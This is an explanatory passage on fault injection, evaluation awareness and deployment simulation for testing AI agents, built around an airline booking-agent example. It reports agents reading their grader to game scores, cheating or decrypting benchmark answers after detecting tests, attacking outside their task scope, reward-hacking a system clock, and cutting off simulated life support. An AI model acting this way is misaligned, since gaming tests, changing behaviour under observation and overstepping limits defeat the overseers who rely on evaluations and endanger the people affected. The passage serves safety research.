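To support their profile, the researchers cite a study of 520 software faults from 18 space missions, in which 61.4% of the faults were bugs that reliably reproduce. The comparison is weak because that share is well below 91.3%, and because a bug that reliably reproduces under the right conditions does not necessarily affect every call.

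The threads also can't show how often faults occur in operation. A bug that spoils a million calls may produce only one thread, and people don't report calls that worked or wrong values they didn't notice. The researchers therefore claim only that their profile matches the relative frequencies in the reports, and they describe it as a stress test.

The injector also delivered intermittent faults far less often than their 8% share of the profile because of how it schedules them. The airline could get better frequencies by counting faults in its own tools' logs, which record every call, whether or not it failed.

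### What can engineers inject?

Engineers can easily inject faults outside the agent, in its tools, files, networks and databases, because the agent learns about such faults through replies that an injector can control. These injected faults still differ from real ones in some ways. *Idempotency Is Not Recovery* describes experiments that stopped programs while they were running and raised errors while the software was saving data, and cautions that these interruptions are not equivalent to every power cut or hardware failure.

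Testers can only partly reproduce real faults in an agent's *context*, which is everything the model reads before choosing its next step. The context may include the agent's earlier messages, notes saved from past tasks and reports from other agents. An airline could add a false line to its agent's notes, such as "this customer has agreed to pay the change fee". This would reproduce the content of a mistaken note but not its cause. If the agent had written the note itself after misreading an email, the email might still be in its context, where it could reveal the mistake or lead the agent to misread it again. Inserting only the false line would leave out the email.

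Mistaken goals and beliefs that come from training are even harder to inject. An agent's tendency to value closing a case over getting it right, for example, isn't stored in a file, so an experimenter can't insert it into a tool's reply. Telling the agent to behave that way would instead test whether it follows the instruction. The experimenter has to train a model to have the flaw. Researchers often call such a model a *model organism*, by analogy with the animals that biologists use in experiments.

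Training a flawed copy of an agent is useful for finding out what the flaw looks like in practice and whether the developer's tests would detect it. But because this training changes the agent, the result doesn't show whether the original, which customers use, has the flaw or how often ordinary training would produce it. When the airline injects a false success message instead, it changes the circumstances and learns how its own agent responds.

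The way researchers inject a fault may affect how realistic it is. Ahmed, Makedonski and Grabowski (2025) compared two methods on models that make predictions in *An Empirical Study of the Realism of Mutants in Deep Learning*. One introduces a fault into the training data or training program and then trains the model. The other alters a trained model, for instance by changing some of its weights. They judged realism by checking whether the same test inputs exposed the artificial fault and a real one. Because training involves chance, they trained each version several times and compared how often each input exposed each fault.

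Faults introduced before training resembled the real ones significantly more closely than faults made by altering finished models. They also take much longer to produce, because each one requires training the model again. Ahmed and colleagues cite earlier studies in which altering finished models was about 60 to 150 times faster. They also note that tools such as the one they used inject one fault at a time, while real deep-learning faults often combine several.

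Their experiment suggests a way to plant more realistic flaws in agents, although it did not involve agents itself. OpenAI's model learned to take control of a machine and change its clock because a training task was broken and the workaround earned a reward. A researcher could recreate such a flaw by putting broken tasks into training and rewarding any workaround. The resulting flaw would probably resemble the natural one more closely than a flaw created by training the model on written examples of misbehaviour.

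Developers could also use planted flaws the way fault seeding uses planted bugs. If auditors detect the flaw in eight of ten deliberately flawed models, the developer might conclude that they would detect 80% of natural flaws. As in fault seeding, this assumes that natural flaws are as easy to find as planted ones, and there are few confirmed natural cases to check that against.

### Slow, shared and unforeseen failures

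Some failures build up over a long time. Suppose an agent saves one wrong note in every 1,000 tasks and never deletes any. After 50,000 tasks it will have about 50 wrong notes, and two of them may together lead it to refund the wrong customer. This kind of failure can't appear in tests that reset the sandbox before each run.

Yuan and colleagues found a way to test ordinary software without waiting for conditions that take a long time to develop. About a quarter of the failures that involved starting a service occurred on long-running systems. One such service normally starts only when a table grows past a certain size, but testers can force it to start immediately. The airline could likewise give its agent a memory containing 50 wrong notes. But it would have to guess what to write in them, and natural wrong notes might be related in ways that random ones aren't. For example, they might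 all come from the same misunderstanding of a fare rule.

Failures that involve many agents may also be hard to reproduce in a small test. Yuan and colleagues found that 98% of the failures they studied could occur on three machines or fewer, even though most had appeared on large clusters, which suggests that a small laboratory is often enough for testing servers. The same may not be true of agents, because they can change one another's behaviour through what they write. About 1,200 agents used the message board before the Hugging Face breach, and a sandbox with three agents might never have produced a busy board. Experimenters can plant the messages, as Slocum and colleagues did, but they have to know what kind of message matters. MCP-Injector's experiment left out systems with several agents, and its profile contains faults in tools but not harmful cooperation between agents.

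A catalogue of past incidents helps least with failures that nobody has imagined. De Rosa and colleagues note that ProFIPy can plant only bugs that match rules somebody has written. Language models can produce bugs outside those rules, as the different failures in OpenStack suggest, but the model De Rosa and colleagues used had also learned from past bugs. A seeding estimate has the same gap, because the estimate of 25 natural bugs will not include any type of bug that testers have no way to notice.

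### Calibration needs the failures it is meant to replace

Developers can assess each of the three parts of representativeness only by comparing injected faults with natural failures. But they turn to injected faults when natural failures become scarce, so they have few available for comparison.

Injected faults resemble real ones most closely when the faults are in tools. *Maximizing Error Injection Realism for Chaos Engineering with System Calls* (Zhang, Morin and colleagues, 2020) describes Phoebe, an injector that accepts an error as realistic only if it has occurred naturally in a production-like environment. Phoebe monitors an application's requests to the operating system, records which ones fail and how often, then makes those errors more frequent. An error that naturally affects one request in a million might affect one in 100 during the experiment. In tests with an email server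 and a file-downloading program, Phoebe observed 84 million natural errors.

The airline could do the same with its booking tool. Improving an agent doesn't make its tools more reliable, so their logs will continue to supply natural faults of known kind and frequency. But Phoebe's rule excludes any error that hasn't happened yet, even one that is likely to happen next year.

Checking the effect is harder because it requires natural faults that the agent encountered, ideally including some it mishandled. At the rates assumed for the airline, a million ordinary bookings would contain about 100 false success messages, and the agent would mishandle about two. Two failures in 100 are consistent with a true rate from about 0.2% to 7%, which is too wide a range to check the 2% measured by injection precisely. If the airline improved the agent until it mishandled one false message in 10,000, it would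 expect one natural failure per 100 million bookings.

The airline can learn more from the cases that the agent handles well. Its nightly comparison with the database identifies the 100 natural false messages, and the airline can look up what the agent did after each one. If the agent checked the booking after 98% of planted messages but only 70% of natural ones, the planted messages must differ from the natural ones in some way that affects the agent's behavior. This comparison requires natural faults but not natural failures of the agent.

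Developers have no equivalent for flaws in the model itself, because a log of tool calls does not record a mistaken goal. They depend on cases in which a natural flaw led to visible misconduct, and they need to be able to reproduce those cases. Faults in simpler models have proved hard to reproduce. Ahmed and colleagues cite one study in which only about 3% of public reports of deep-learning faults were reproducible, and another in which only 52% of the faults in collections curated by researchers were reproduced.

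Developers can keep full records of natural failures while they still have them, including the tool replies, the agent's context and the exact model version. They could then replay an old failure, inject an imitation of it into the same model and compare the results. Such comparisons become less relevant as tools and models change. MCP-Injector's profile, for example, describes public projects as they were in September 2025.

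## Does an agent behave differently when it suspects a test?

The airline could copy a natural false success message exactly and still get a misleading result, because something else in the sandbox might reveal the test to the agent. Engineers who test servers rarely have this worry, because a server would behave differently during a test only if a programmer had written code to detect it. Netflix, for example, tags treated requests as part of an experiment, but the tag doesn't make its servers handle them more carefully.

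An agent reads everything in its context, including details the experimenter never meant as information. A customer named "Test User", a database with a single booking or a clock that never moves may suggest that nothing real is at stake. Researchers use the term *evaluation awareness* when a model recognises or suspects that it is being tested.

### Recognising a test and mentioning it

A model may be able to recognise a test when asked, yet never consider during the task whether it is being tested. It may also suspect a test without mentioning it, or mention it without changing its behaviour. Only a change in behaviour affects the failure rate, but recognition when asked and stated suspicion are easier to measure.

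Williams and colleagues took three such measurements on OpenAI's GPT-5.2. They showed finished conversations to separate copies of the model and asked whether each came from real use or an evaluation. One monitor searched the model's reasoning for statements that someone was testing its alignment (whether it behaves as its developers intend), and another looked for *metagaming*, which is reasoning about how somebody will oversee or grade the work.

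| Measure | Traditional tests | Real ChatGPT traffic |
|---|---|---|
| Classified as a test when asked | 98.9–100% | 5.38% |
| Reasoning mentions an alignment test | 1.2–26.8% of alignment tests | 0.018% |
| Metagaming | 62–76% of alignment tests | 0.12% |

GPT-5.2 recognised nearly every test when asked, mostly from obvious cues such as exam-style questions or a request to save the answer in a file called "solution.py". But it mentioned being tested in at most about a quarter of alignment test cases. Many of the real conversations it mistook for tests came from users trying out the model or wanting help with schoolwork.

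A low score on one measure of evaluation awareness doesn't guarantee a low score on another. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) compared several such measures across open models, and only one of the 15 correlations between them was statistically significant.

A model's stated suspicions are a particularly poor guide, because it can recognise a test without mentioning it. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) describes a model that researchers trained to add type hints, which are optional labels, to its Python code during evaluations but not in deployment. Type hints in its code therefore show that the model has recognised a test, even when its reasoning doesn't mention one.

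This makes some recent figures hard to interpret. According to the news site Forkast, the testing organisation Apollo Research found that GPT-5.6 Sol voiced awareness of alignment tests in 16% of samples, down from 43% for a version of GPT-5.5. The newer model may have recognised fewer tests, or it may have recognised just as many and mentioned fewer.

Anthropic tries to get around this by examining a model's internal activity as well as its words. For Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026, a judge model classified 43% of audit transcripts as cases where awareness of a test had shaped a real choice, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models (cheema, 2026, *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*). cheema objects that Anthropic reported neither the direction nor the size of the effect on behaviour. The 43% could include agents that became more careful, became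 less careful, or merely changed the wording of a reply.

### Suspicion that makes an agent more careful

The usual worry is that an agent behaves better under observation. *SayDo* (Alt, 2026) tested this with tasks in which following an ordinary instruction would cause harm. One instruction, for example, would have a robot put a *Salmonella* culture in a reagent fridge. In some episodes the model had to give a single answer or plan, while in others it controlled a robot step by step and saw the results.

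In early versions, models that met the hazard straight away often suspected a test, so Alt put one or two harmless tasks before the hazard. Even then, the visible reasoning suggested suspicion in 19% of hazardous single-answer episodes and 6% of step-by-step ones. Most of these episodes came from DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, which acted unsafely in 24% of the episodes where it suspected a test and in 39% of the others. Two other open models also acted unsafely less often when they suspected a test.

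If suspicion caused the difference, the benchmark makes these models look safer than they would be in a real laboratory. But the type of episode may explain part of the difference. Suspicion was more common in single-answer episodes, and DeepSeek's model was far safer when it answered questions in a chat (2% unsafe) than when it controlled the simulated robot (80%).

Experiments that directly change how much a model suspects a test give stronger evidence. In one, described in an Anthropic system card passage quoted in *Igor Ivanov's Shortform*, researchers suppressed a pattern in a Claude model's internal activity that distinguishes tests from ordinary conversations. The model then mentioned tests less and misbehaved moderately more. Suppressing random patterns had a much smaller effect, so the change probably wasn't just a result of tampering with the model.

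*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes a similar result from 2025, in which reasoning about being evaluated reduced the rate of covert actions. Some of the improvement after training a model not to scheme may therefore come from the model recognising the tests. The paper also reports that training models on documents about evaluation design made them score as safer, although the models never mentioned a test.

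Claude Fable 5.2, a version of Mythos 5.2 for general use, may be more sensitive to signs of a test than its predecessor, Fable 5.1. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) put the model in an environment designed to tempt it to cheat, and it took a shortcut in 34% of runs. The rate fell to 7% after peralice added a line identifying the environment as part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same line lowered Fable 5.1's rate only from 57% to 53%.

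peralice calls the work tentative. It took a couple of days, and the comparison used one environment and one added line, chosen because it had seemed the most telling in earlier tests. Fable 5.2 also cheated on an ordinary programming task with exploitable flaws, which suggests that a good score on deliberate traps may not carry over to accidental ones.

### Suspicion that makes no difference, or does harm

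In other experiments, saying that they were being tested had only a limited effect on how the open models studied behaved on benchmarks. Knecht, Florin and Hagendorff, whose work is cited in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, compared answers with and without such statements, and also inserted this kind of reasoning themselves.

Suspecting a test can also encourage an agent to misbehave. Slocum and colleagues gave GLM 5.2 a spreadsheet task that needed the internet, but deliberately broke its route online. The agent noticed the broken route and, partly because of it, concluded that the task was a benchmark built to test its abilities. That conclusion led it to try more inventive attacks outside the scope of its work.

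In another of their sandboxes, some agents broke into the testing system and read the program that scored them. They worked out that asking other agents for help would raise their score, so they asked, although these requests were the misbehaviour being measured. Slocum and colleagues excluded those runs. Including them would have overstated how often agents ask for help when they don't know that their requests are being counted.

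An agent that identifies a test may use that knowledge to cheat. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) describes cases where the model recognised a web-search benchmark and decrypted its answers.

The most serious cases happened outside any sandbox. Taraz, Kumar and Abdelnabi (2026) point out in *Trilemma* that the agents in AISI's July incident repeatedly reasoned that they might be in a simulation, and explained away evidence to the contrary, while acting against real people on the real internet. OpenAI's agents knew that they were working on a public benchmark when they attacked Hugging Face. An agent that correctly believes it is being tested can still wrongly assume that its actions have no consequences.

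An agent may therefore behave well because it has recognised a test, or behave badly in real use because it has wrongly suspected one.

### What the agent thinks the test is for

Hsu and Arnesen (2026) of OpenAI offer an explanation for these mixed results in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*. They compared safety evaluations with similar decisions in real use, focusing on long tasks in which an agent meets a warning, restriction or obstacle and has to decide what to do. All six models did worse in the evaluations than in real use, whereas the usual worry is that models do better when tested. The gap was largest for the models that most often wrongly stated what the evaluation was measuring.

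They then varied what they told the agents. Telling an agent that it was in an evaluation made no significant difference. Telling it the correct objective substantially improved its performance, while an incorrect objective substantially worsened it.

An agent may look up the booking before it replies if it thinks the airline is testing accuracy, but may skip the lookup if it thinks the test is about speed. Beliefs about what is being tested may also explain why peralice's single line had such a large effect on Fable 5.2. The line mentioned that the benchmark measured behaviour, which comes close to stating the objective.

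Suspecting a test can greatly raise or lower an agent's measured failure rate. Suppose the airline's agent suspects a test in 80% of the injected runs, and gives the wrong date in 1% of those runs and 6% of the rest. The experiment would measure a failure rate of 0.8 × 1% + 0.2 × 6% = 2%. If the agent never suspected a test during real bookings, its failure rate after a natural false message would be 6%, three times as high. Repeating the experiment would make the 2% estimate more precise but would not correct this error.

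The airline could compare runs in which the agent said it suspected a test with runs in which it didn't, but this would miss any suspicion the agent didn't mention. A better check would be to add or remove cues that suggest a test and see whether the failure rate changes.

### Removing the clues

Experimenters can also try to make the sandbox more convincing. Habdank (2026), in *Can agents whose sole duty is to keep humans alive be hijacked*, put agents in charge of life support in a simulated lunar habitat with a crew of four. After a period of routine work, the agents received messages arguing that keeping the crew alive was not their job.

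In early runs, the agents spotted several flaws in the simulation. Equipment readings were zero because the simulated plant had never run. Timestamps counted up from zero, two consecutive readings showed the same time, and crew members had placeholder names. One agent found files outside its workspace that labelled the messages as test material, and it refused to follow those messages.

Habdank ran the plant for 24 simulated hours before each agent took over, switched to calendar dates and realistic names, made each tool call advance the clock, and restricted access to files. The agents then stopped describing the habitat as a simulation in their reports. In 672 episodes, only three reports used the word "simulation" or a close variant, and none claimed that the agent was in one.

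The agents' reasoning differed from their reports. Grok 4.7 used words such as "simulated" in its reasoning before the messages began in 75% of the episodes with recorded reasoning, compared with 8% for Grok 4.6 and between 3% and 34% for three versions of GPT-6. GPT-5.6 and the Claude models returned no reasoning to check. The word count is a rough measure, since an agent might use "simulated" while reasoning about how the plant works, but it shows that clean reports didn't prove the agents believed the habitat was real.

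Referring to a simulation didn't make Grok 4.7 safer. When the system prompt told it to treat the messages as its own assignment, it cut off life support in all six episodes, and it had referred to a simulation in five of them. When the prompt presented the messages as coming from a peer, it again referred to a simulation in five of six episodes but never cut off life support. In these few runs, the source of the messages mattered more than the suspicion. Still, cutting off life support in what it has called a simulation doesn't show that an agent would do the same to real people.

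The flaws that Habdank repaired were unplanned faults in the test environment. An airline that injects one false message into a sandbox with a frozen clock is testing the agent's response to both the message and the clock. The early agents happened to mention what they had noticed, but the airline can't count on that, and it may not be able to anticipate every clue.

### Replaying real conversations

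Williams and colleagues avoided most of this work by starting from conversations that had really happened. Their method, *deployment simulation*, has five steps:

1. Take a random sample of recent conversations with the current model, and cut each one off just after a message from the user.
2. Have the new model write the next response.
3. Search the responses for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has seen before.
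4. Count the known kinds with automatic graders, and use the results to forecast how often each will occur after release.
5. After release, apply the same graders to real traffic and compare.

The researchers analysed about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from four releases in the GPT-5 series, between August 2025 and March 2026. The forecasts covered 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as producing forbidden content or deceiving the user about a tool. The researchers fixed the forecasts for GPT-5.4 before looking at the real results, but the forecasts for earlier models were retrospective.

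In OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), GPT-5.2 classified 5.1% of the replayed conversations as evaluations, compared with 5.4% of real traffic. Stated suspicion of being tested and metagaming were also within a factor of 2.6 of their rates in real traffic.

The forecasts were best at predicting whether problems would become more or less common. For kinds of forbidden content whose real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, deployment simulation predicted the direction correctly 92% of the time. OpenAI's existing tests were right 54% of the time, close to chance. Both methods gave forecasts only for forbidden content. Across all tracked kinds of misbehaviour that changed this much, deployment simulation was right 84% of the time.

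The existing tests also used prompts from real users, but OpenAI had selected them because they had made earlier models misbehave. Realistic prompts are therefore not enough to predict what will happen after release if they are selected in an unusual way.

Forecasts of the exact rates were less impressive. The median error was a factor of 1.5, so a forecast of 15 cases per 100,000 might correspond to a real rate of 10. For GPT-5.4, deployment simulation did no better overall than assuming that every rate would stay the same as the previous model's. That assumption was hard to beat because many rates had barely changed. Among the 11 rates that had changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation gave the better forecast for 8.

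The least accurate forecast was for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator but presents the action as a search. Williams and colleagues forecast 1.7 cases per 100,000 responses for GPT-5.4, but the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high.

To find the cause of such errors, they replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations with GPT-5.4. The model and the conversations were the same, so any difference from its real rates had to come from the replay. The replay caused most of the largest errors, and without it the worst would have been a factor of about 2.5. They suspect the software they used to run the model, which differed from the software that serves customers, and they have since replaced it. The errors show that a small difference in the test setup can matter a lot even when the model seems unable to notice it.

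### Language models that imitate tools

Replaying an agent's work is harder than replaying a chat because an agent may make hundreds of tool calls, and the files and websites it used may have changed since. Letting an unreleased model act on live systems would risk the harm the test is meant to predict.

Williams and colleagues therefore had another language model write the tools' replies. They tried this on about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI employees, and gave the simulator four aids:

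- **The original session.** If the new agent makes the same call as the old one, the simulator can return the same result.
- **The code as it was at the time.** The simulator can run many commands on a copy and report what actually happens.
- **A database of past calls and replies.** This shows what each tool's output normally looks like.
- **Read-only access to network services.** The simulator can look things up but can't change anything.

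To check the results, GPT-5.4 was given two continuations of the same session, one real and one simulated, and asked to pick the real one. It mistook the simulated one for the real one 11.6% of the time without the aids and 49.5% of the time with all four, nearly the 50% expected from guessing.

That is a strong result for such a difficult setting, but GPT-5.4 was both the simulator and the judge, so a more capable model might notice differences that it missed. In a second, reassuring check, GPT-5.4 repeated its own sessions with simulated tools and misbehaved at rates close to those in the real sessions.

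### What replay cannot find

Deployment simulation can only measure failures that are fairly common. OpenAI doesn't expect its experiments to measure anything that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. The airline's wrong dates, at two per million bookings, would fall below that limit. A catastrophe that occurs once in ten million conversations would have about a 10% chance of appearing in a sample of a million.

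A larger sample of old conversations would help find rare failures, but not failures that come from new abilities. If the next version of the airline's agent can issue refunds, no old conversation will include a customer who asks it for one. An agent that is better at hacking may use an old tool in ways its predecessor never tried. In both cases, the old conversations may not include a situation in which the new agent would fail.

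The method has other gaps too:

- **Only the next response is new.** The earlier messages come from the old model, and the user can't react to what the new one does. Early experiments with more turns didn't noticeably improve the forecasts, but slow failures that build up over many exchanges could still escape.
- **The graders can miss things.** They often rely on the model's written reasoning to detect deception, which would stop working if models learned to hide their intentions.
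- **Outsiders lack the data.** With WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024, the average error in the rates was a factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for OpenAI's recent data.

The sample also left out business customers, conversations with attached files and OpenAI's coding product, so the forecasts about rates come mainly from chat. The evidence about agents comes from a separate experiment on the company's own staff.

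### Planting faults in replayed work

Fault injection could fill part of the gap by adding rare faults to replays, which provide a realistic setting but contain few such faults. The airline could replay real booking sessions with its new agent, plant a false success message in some of them, and see what the agent tells the customer.

The airline would then have to weight the measured failure rate by how often the fault occurs naturally, as with faults injected in a sandbox. Williams and colleagues suggest a similar correction for rare risks, using a sample of conversations skewed towards misbehaviour.

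Researchers have tried parts of this. Lim and Neo came close in their coding audits, where they continued recorded sessions with simulated tools and made a login fail. However, they were studying whether agents overstep their instructions and did not forecast rates in deployment. *AgentCheck* replays a run with one tool reply altered, finds the first point where the agent's behaviour changes, and can repeat the same fault to check a proposed repair, but it starts from a run the tester has just made rather than a customer's session.

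*VERSE* (2026), a system for improving the harnesses around agents, injected faults into 297 recorded runs in which an agent had solved its task. It first checked that each run still succeeded when replayed unchanged. Williams and colleagues did not report adding any outages beyond those in the original sessions. No published experiment appears to have injected faults into a representative sample of real work and then compared its forecast with what happened after release.

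Suppose the booking change succeeded in the original session, and a later lookup showed Thursday. If the airline plants a false success message and the new agent makes the same lookup, a simulator that copies the old reply will also show Thursday. The agent would then have no evidence that the message is false. The injector has to give the simulator the unchanged booking date, Tuesday, and every later reply has to match it.

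The planted fault might also arouse suspicion, as the broken connection did with GLM 5.2. The airline could ask a model to classify replays with and without the fault, as Williams and colleagues did with tests and real traffic. Some increase in suspicion would be realistic, because a natural fault can look odd too, so the fairest comparison is with replays of sessions in which the booking tool really did drop a change. If the agent finds the planted fault much more suspicious than the natural one, the airline should correct the planted fault before trusting the failure rate.

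Some evidence suggests that tests based on real events can lead to safer agents. After incidents with a long-running model, OpenAI built adversarial tests from the failures it had observed, and found that improving performance on these tests led to safer behaviour in production. Those tests started from failures that had already happened, but planting faults in replayed work would let a developer study a known fault before it caused any observed failure.

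## Can faults be injected into live deployments to test agents and their supervisors?

Sandboxes and replays leave some doubt about how an agent would behave in real use. Reliability engineers would resolve this doubt by running the experiment in production. To do this, the airline would cancel a few real booking changes while telling its agent that they had succeeded.

The main argument for injecting faults in production is that no test environment reproduces real traffic. InfoQ's *Implementing Chaos Engineering in Financial Payment Systems* describes a test environment that matched the live one in hardware, network layout, settings and rate of payments, which were simulated. It still lacked the irregular changes in volume, timing and content that real customers produce, so a system could pass there and fail in production. An airline's sandbox has the same limitation, because its scripted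 customers are unlikely to paste in half an email or change their minds midway.

A live experiment also gives an agent less reason to suspect a test. The customers, the clock and the booking history are all real, so only the planted fault could reveal the experiment. If the airline's agent mishandles 2% of false success messages in a sandbox but 6% when it doesn't suspect a test, a live experiment could show the difference. The agent might still be suspicious, since the agents in AISI's July incident repeatedly wondered whether they were in a simulation while acting on the real internet.

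### What agents change

Netflix can restore its service by ending an experiment, but if an agent gave up a seat while trying to recover from an injected fault, removing the fault would not bring the seat back.

The blast radius also depends on what the agent decides to do. An airline that plants a fault in 1% of tasks limits how often its agent encounters the fault, but not what the agent does next. The agent might email a hotel about the new date, or save a note that changes how other agents handle later bookings. This could harm people whose own tasks contained no fault.

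Those people have not agreed to take part, and neither have the customers. A Netflix viewer in an experiment might have to find their place in a film again, whereas a passenger with the wrong date might miss a funeral. Customers accept that services sometimes break, but many would object to an airline misleading them on purpose. The airline could ask for volunteers, such as employees booking their own holidays, and promise to fix anything that goes wrong. The volunteers would know about the experiment, but their bookings would still look ordinary to the agent.

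### Lessons from payment systems

Some of these problems already arise in software that moves money. InfoQ lists three assumptions of standard chaos practice that fail in payment systems:

- **Engineers can stop the experiment cleanly.** Stopping it doesn't stop the payments already in progress, which may have taken a customer's money without passing it on.
- **Engineers can define the blast radius in advance.** One small program that settles payments in batches may handle thousands of transactions, even though it is a tiny share of the running software.
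- **Engineers can experiment freely in production.** Security standards and most banking regulations require approval for any deliberate disruption.

In one experiment, engineers simulated the loss of a rented server 58 seconds into a nightly job that settled about 50,000 transactions in 75 seconds. The interruption left 14,000 transactions listed as started in the company's database but missing from the clearing house's records. The recovery program recognised only finished and unstarted transactions, so staff spent six hours sorting them out by hand. The engineers then moved the job to servers that the provider would not reclaim at short notice.

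An agent that stops halfway through cancelling and rebooking a flight leaves a similar mess. That mess may be harder to clean up, because the agent can take different steps each time and no recovery program will cover them all.

InfoQ recommends working up to the riskiest services in four stages. Most teams take six to twelve months to reach the fourth stage safely. The right-hand column of this table lists possible equivalents for the airline.

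| Stage | Payment system | Booking agent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A copy of the system with simulated traffic | A sandbox with replayed bookings |
| 2 | Live services that don't process payments, such as reports | A live agent that can only look things up |
| 3 | Live backup services, at the quietest time of the week | A live agent making changes that the airline can reverse |
| 4 | The main payment services, with automatic rollback | A live agent that issues refunds and charges cards |

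InfoQ advises engineers to write down, before each experiment begins, the condition for stopping it, and to automate the stop instead of relying on someone's judgement at the time. For payments, the condition might be a limit on failed transactions or on the age of the oldest unresolved transaction.

The fourth stage may never suit an agent. Rollback works in a payment system when engineers know which steps to reverse, but an agent may have taken steps that nobody planned for.

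### A limited live experiment

The airline could start with an agent that only answers questions. It might give the agent an outdated departure time and see whether the agent notices the conflict with the ticket. Wrong answers can still mislead customers, so the harness should hold each reply until a separate program has checked it.

The false success message is riskier, but the airline can make most of its effects reversible. Before planting the fault, the airline reserves the Thursday seat for the customer. The injector cancels the change, delivers the success message and waits for the agent's reply. If the agent says the flight has moved, the injector saves the change, which makes the statement true. If the agent notices the problem and tries again, the second attempt works normally. If the agent tries to cancel the booking, the request goes to an employee who knows about the experiment.

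This protects the passenger, but it means the experiment can't show how often the agent would do irreversible damage. Live experiments that are safe enough to run will therefore reveal more about ordinary mistakes than about disasters.

If the airline handles 10,000 booking changes a day, it can plant 150 false messages in ten days by choosing 15 tasks a day, or 0.15% of the total. It could also set the test to stop automatically if the agent gives two wrong dates in the first 20 injected tasks. An agent with a true failure rate of 2% would trigger this stop about 6% of the time, and one with a rate of 20% would trigger it 93% of the time. The stop doesn't protect customers affected before it triggers, and a coding agent has wiped a database in nine seconds, so the airline needs to restrict the agent's tools before it plants anything.

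Amazon's cloud business, AWS, advises developers of agent systems to inject faults at least once a month, in non-production environments rather than live ones (*AGENTREL06-BP03 Regularly test degraded system performance*). Developers should decide in advance which fallback should start, how much loss of capability is acceptable and how long recovery should take, and they should not release a new version that fails. The faults AWS mentions, such as failed machines and broken network connections, test the system around the agent more than the agent's judgement, so the airline would need to add false success messages itself.

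AWS's caution seems right for agents that can spend money or delete data. For other agents, a small live experiment is most useful as a check on the sandbox. But 150 runs in each setting may not be enough to compare failure rates. At rates of 2% and 6%, the airline would expect three failures in the sandbox and nine in production, a gap that could easily be due to chance. It would learn more by comparing a common behavior, such as how often the agent looks up the booking before it replies.

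### Why people miss rare failures

If the airline doesn't want to rely on the agent alone, it could require an employee to approve every large refund the agent proposes. But as the agent improves, the employee will see fewer refunds worth rejecting, and people are more likely to miss things they rarely see. Psychologists call this the *low-prevalence effect*.

Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues demonstrated the effect in 2005 with an artificial baggage-screening task. When they cut the share of bags containing a target from 50% to 1%, the proportion of targets that people missed rose fourfold (Chen and Howe, 2016, *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*).

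In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) tested experts during their normal work. Over nine months, they added 100 old mammograms, 50 with cancer and 50 without, to the cases that 14 radiologists were reading at a hospital. This raised the share of cases with cancer from about 0.3% to about 1%. The radiologists had agreed to take part, but none reported recognising an added case. They missed 30% of the added cancers.

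Six of the radiologists later read all 100 cases in a laboratory, where half the cases had cancer, and missed only 12% of the cancers. Seven of the 15 cancers missed in the clinic were found by all six. The clinic and the laboratory differed in other ways, so the rarity of cancer in the clinic may not explain the whole gap. But poor motivation is an unlikely explanation, because radiologists would presumably try harder when they think a real patient is involved.

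People are also more likely to miss a particular target if it rarely appears. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes a baggage-screening game with 78 illegal items. Players found 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. An employee who often sees refunds for the wrong amount might therefore still miss a rare refund to the wrong person.

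Psychologists disagree about how much of the effect is carelessness. *Rare targets are rarely missed in correctable search* (2007) argues that people speed up when targets are rare and can correct many of their misses if given the chance. Chen and Howe reply that a chance to reconsider works for easy searches but doesn't remove the effect in difficult ones. An "Are you sure?" button might therefore stop an employee from approving an obviously bad refund by reflex, but it probably wouldn't help with a subtle one.

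Rarity can also have the opposite effect. *The low-prevalence effect vs. prevalence induced concept change* (Cox, 2026) contrasts these experiments with others in which people counted more things as targets when targets became rarer. An employee who seldom sees a bad refund could similarly start rejecting harmless ones. Earlier work suggests that which effect occurs depends on whether people receive feedback.

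All this evidence comes from people searching images. Approving an agent's actions involves reading and reasoning, and the agent may supply a persuasive explanation, so the effect could be much larger or smaller. The airline still has good reason to measure how many bad actions its staff catch.

### Fictitious weapons at airports

Airports have the same problem, because screeners almost never see a real bomb. Many use *threat image projection*, in which the X-ray machine adds a stored image of a weapon to the image of a passenger's bag. When screeners see something suspicious, they press a button, and the machine immediately shows whether the threat was an added image. If it was, the screener examines the bag again without it; otherwise, staff search the bag.

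Airports in the European Union must give extra training to screeners who score below a threshold, and some airports also reward or penalise screeners according to their scores.

The scores do seem to reflect how well screeners detect real threats. In *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues analysed about 1.2 million fictitious threats projected to 728 screeners at a European airport over four years. Screeners' scores predicted their results in nearly 1,200 covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through security. An earlier study had found a modest correlation in one set of data and none in another, so this much larger sample is valuable.

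The system may also make screeners better at finding weapons, but this is less certain. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, cite research in which detection improved at airports that adopted the system compared with airports that didn't. Screeners also said it made the work more engaging. But the performance data are classified, so outside researchers can't easily check how the benefit depends on the choice or frequency of images.

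Fictitious threats can look fake, much as a sandbox can. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022), 51 screeners rated 600 of the images and judged that 34% contained a visible flaw or an unrealistic scene, such as a weapon that seemed to pass through a shoe or a gun lying on top of a small purse. The figure was 65% when the machine had added the threat to loose items in a tray and 8% when it had added it to a bag. Screeners who learn to look for such flaws could score well on the fictitious threats and still miss a real weapon.

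Another problem is that images that are too easy produce unreliable scores. Hofer and Schwaninger (2005), in *Using threat image projection data for assessing individual screener performance*, found that when nearly everyone scored highly, scores from odd and even days barely agreed, despite seven months of data. With a harder set of images for checked luggage, one month of scores was enough for reasonable agreement.

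### Planting bad actions for approvers

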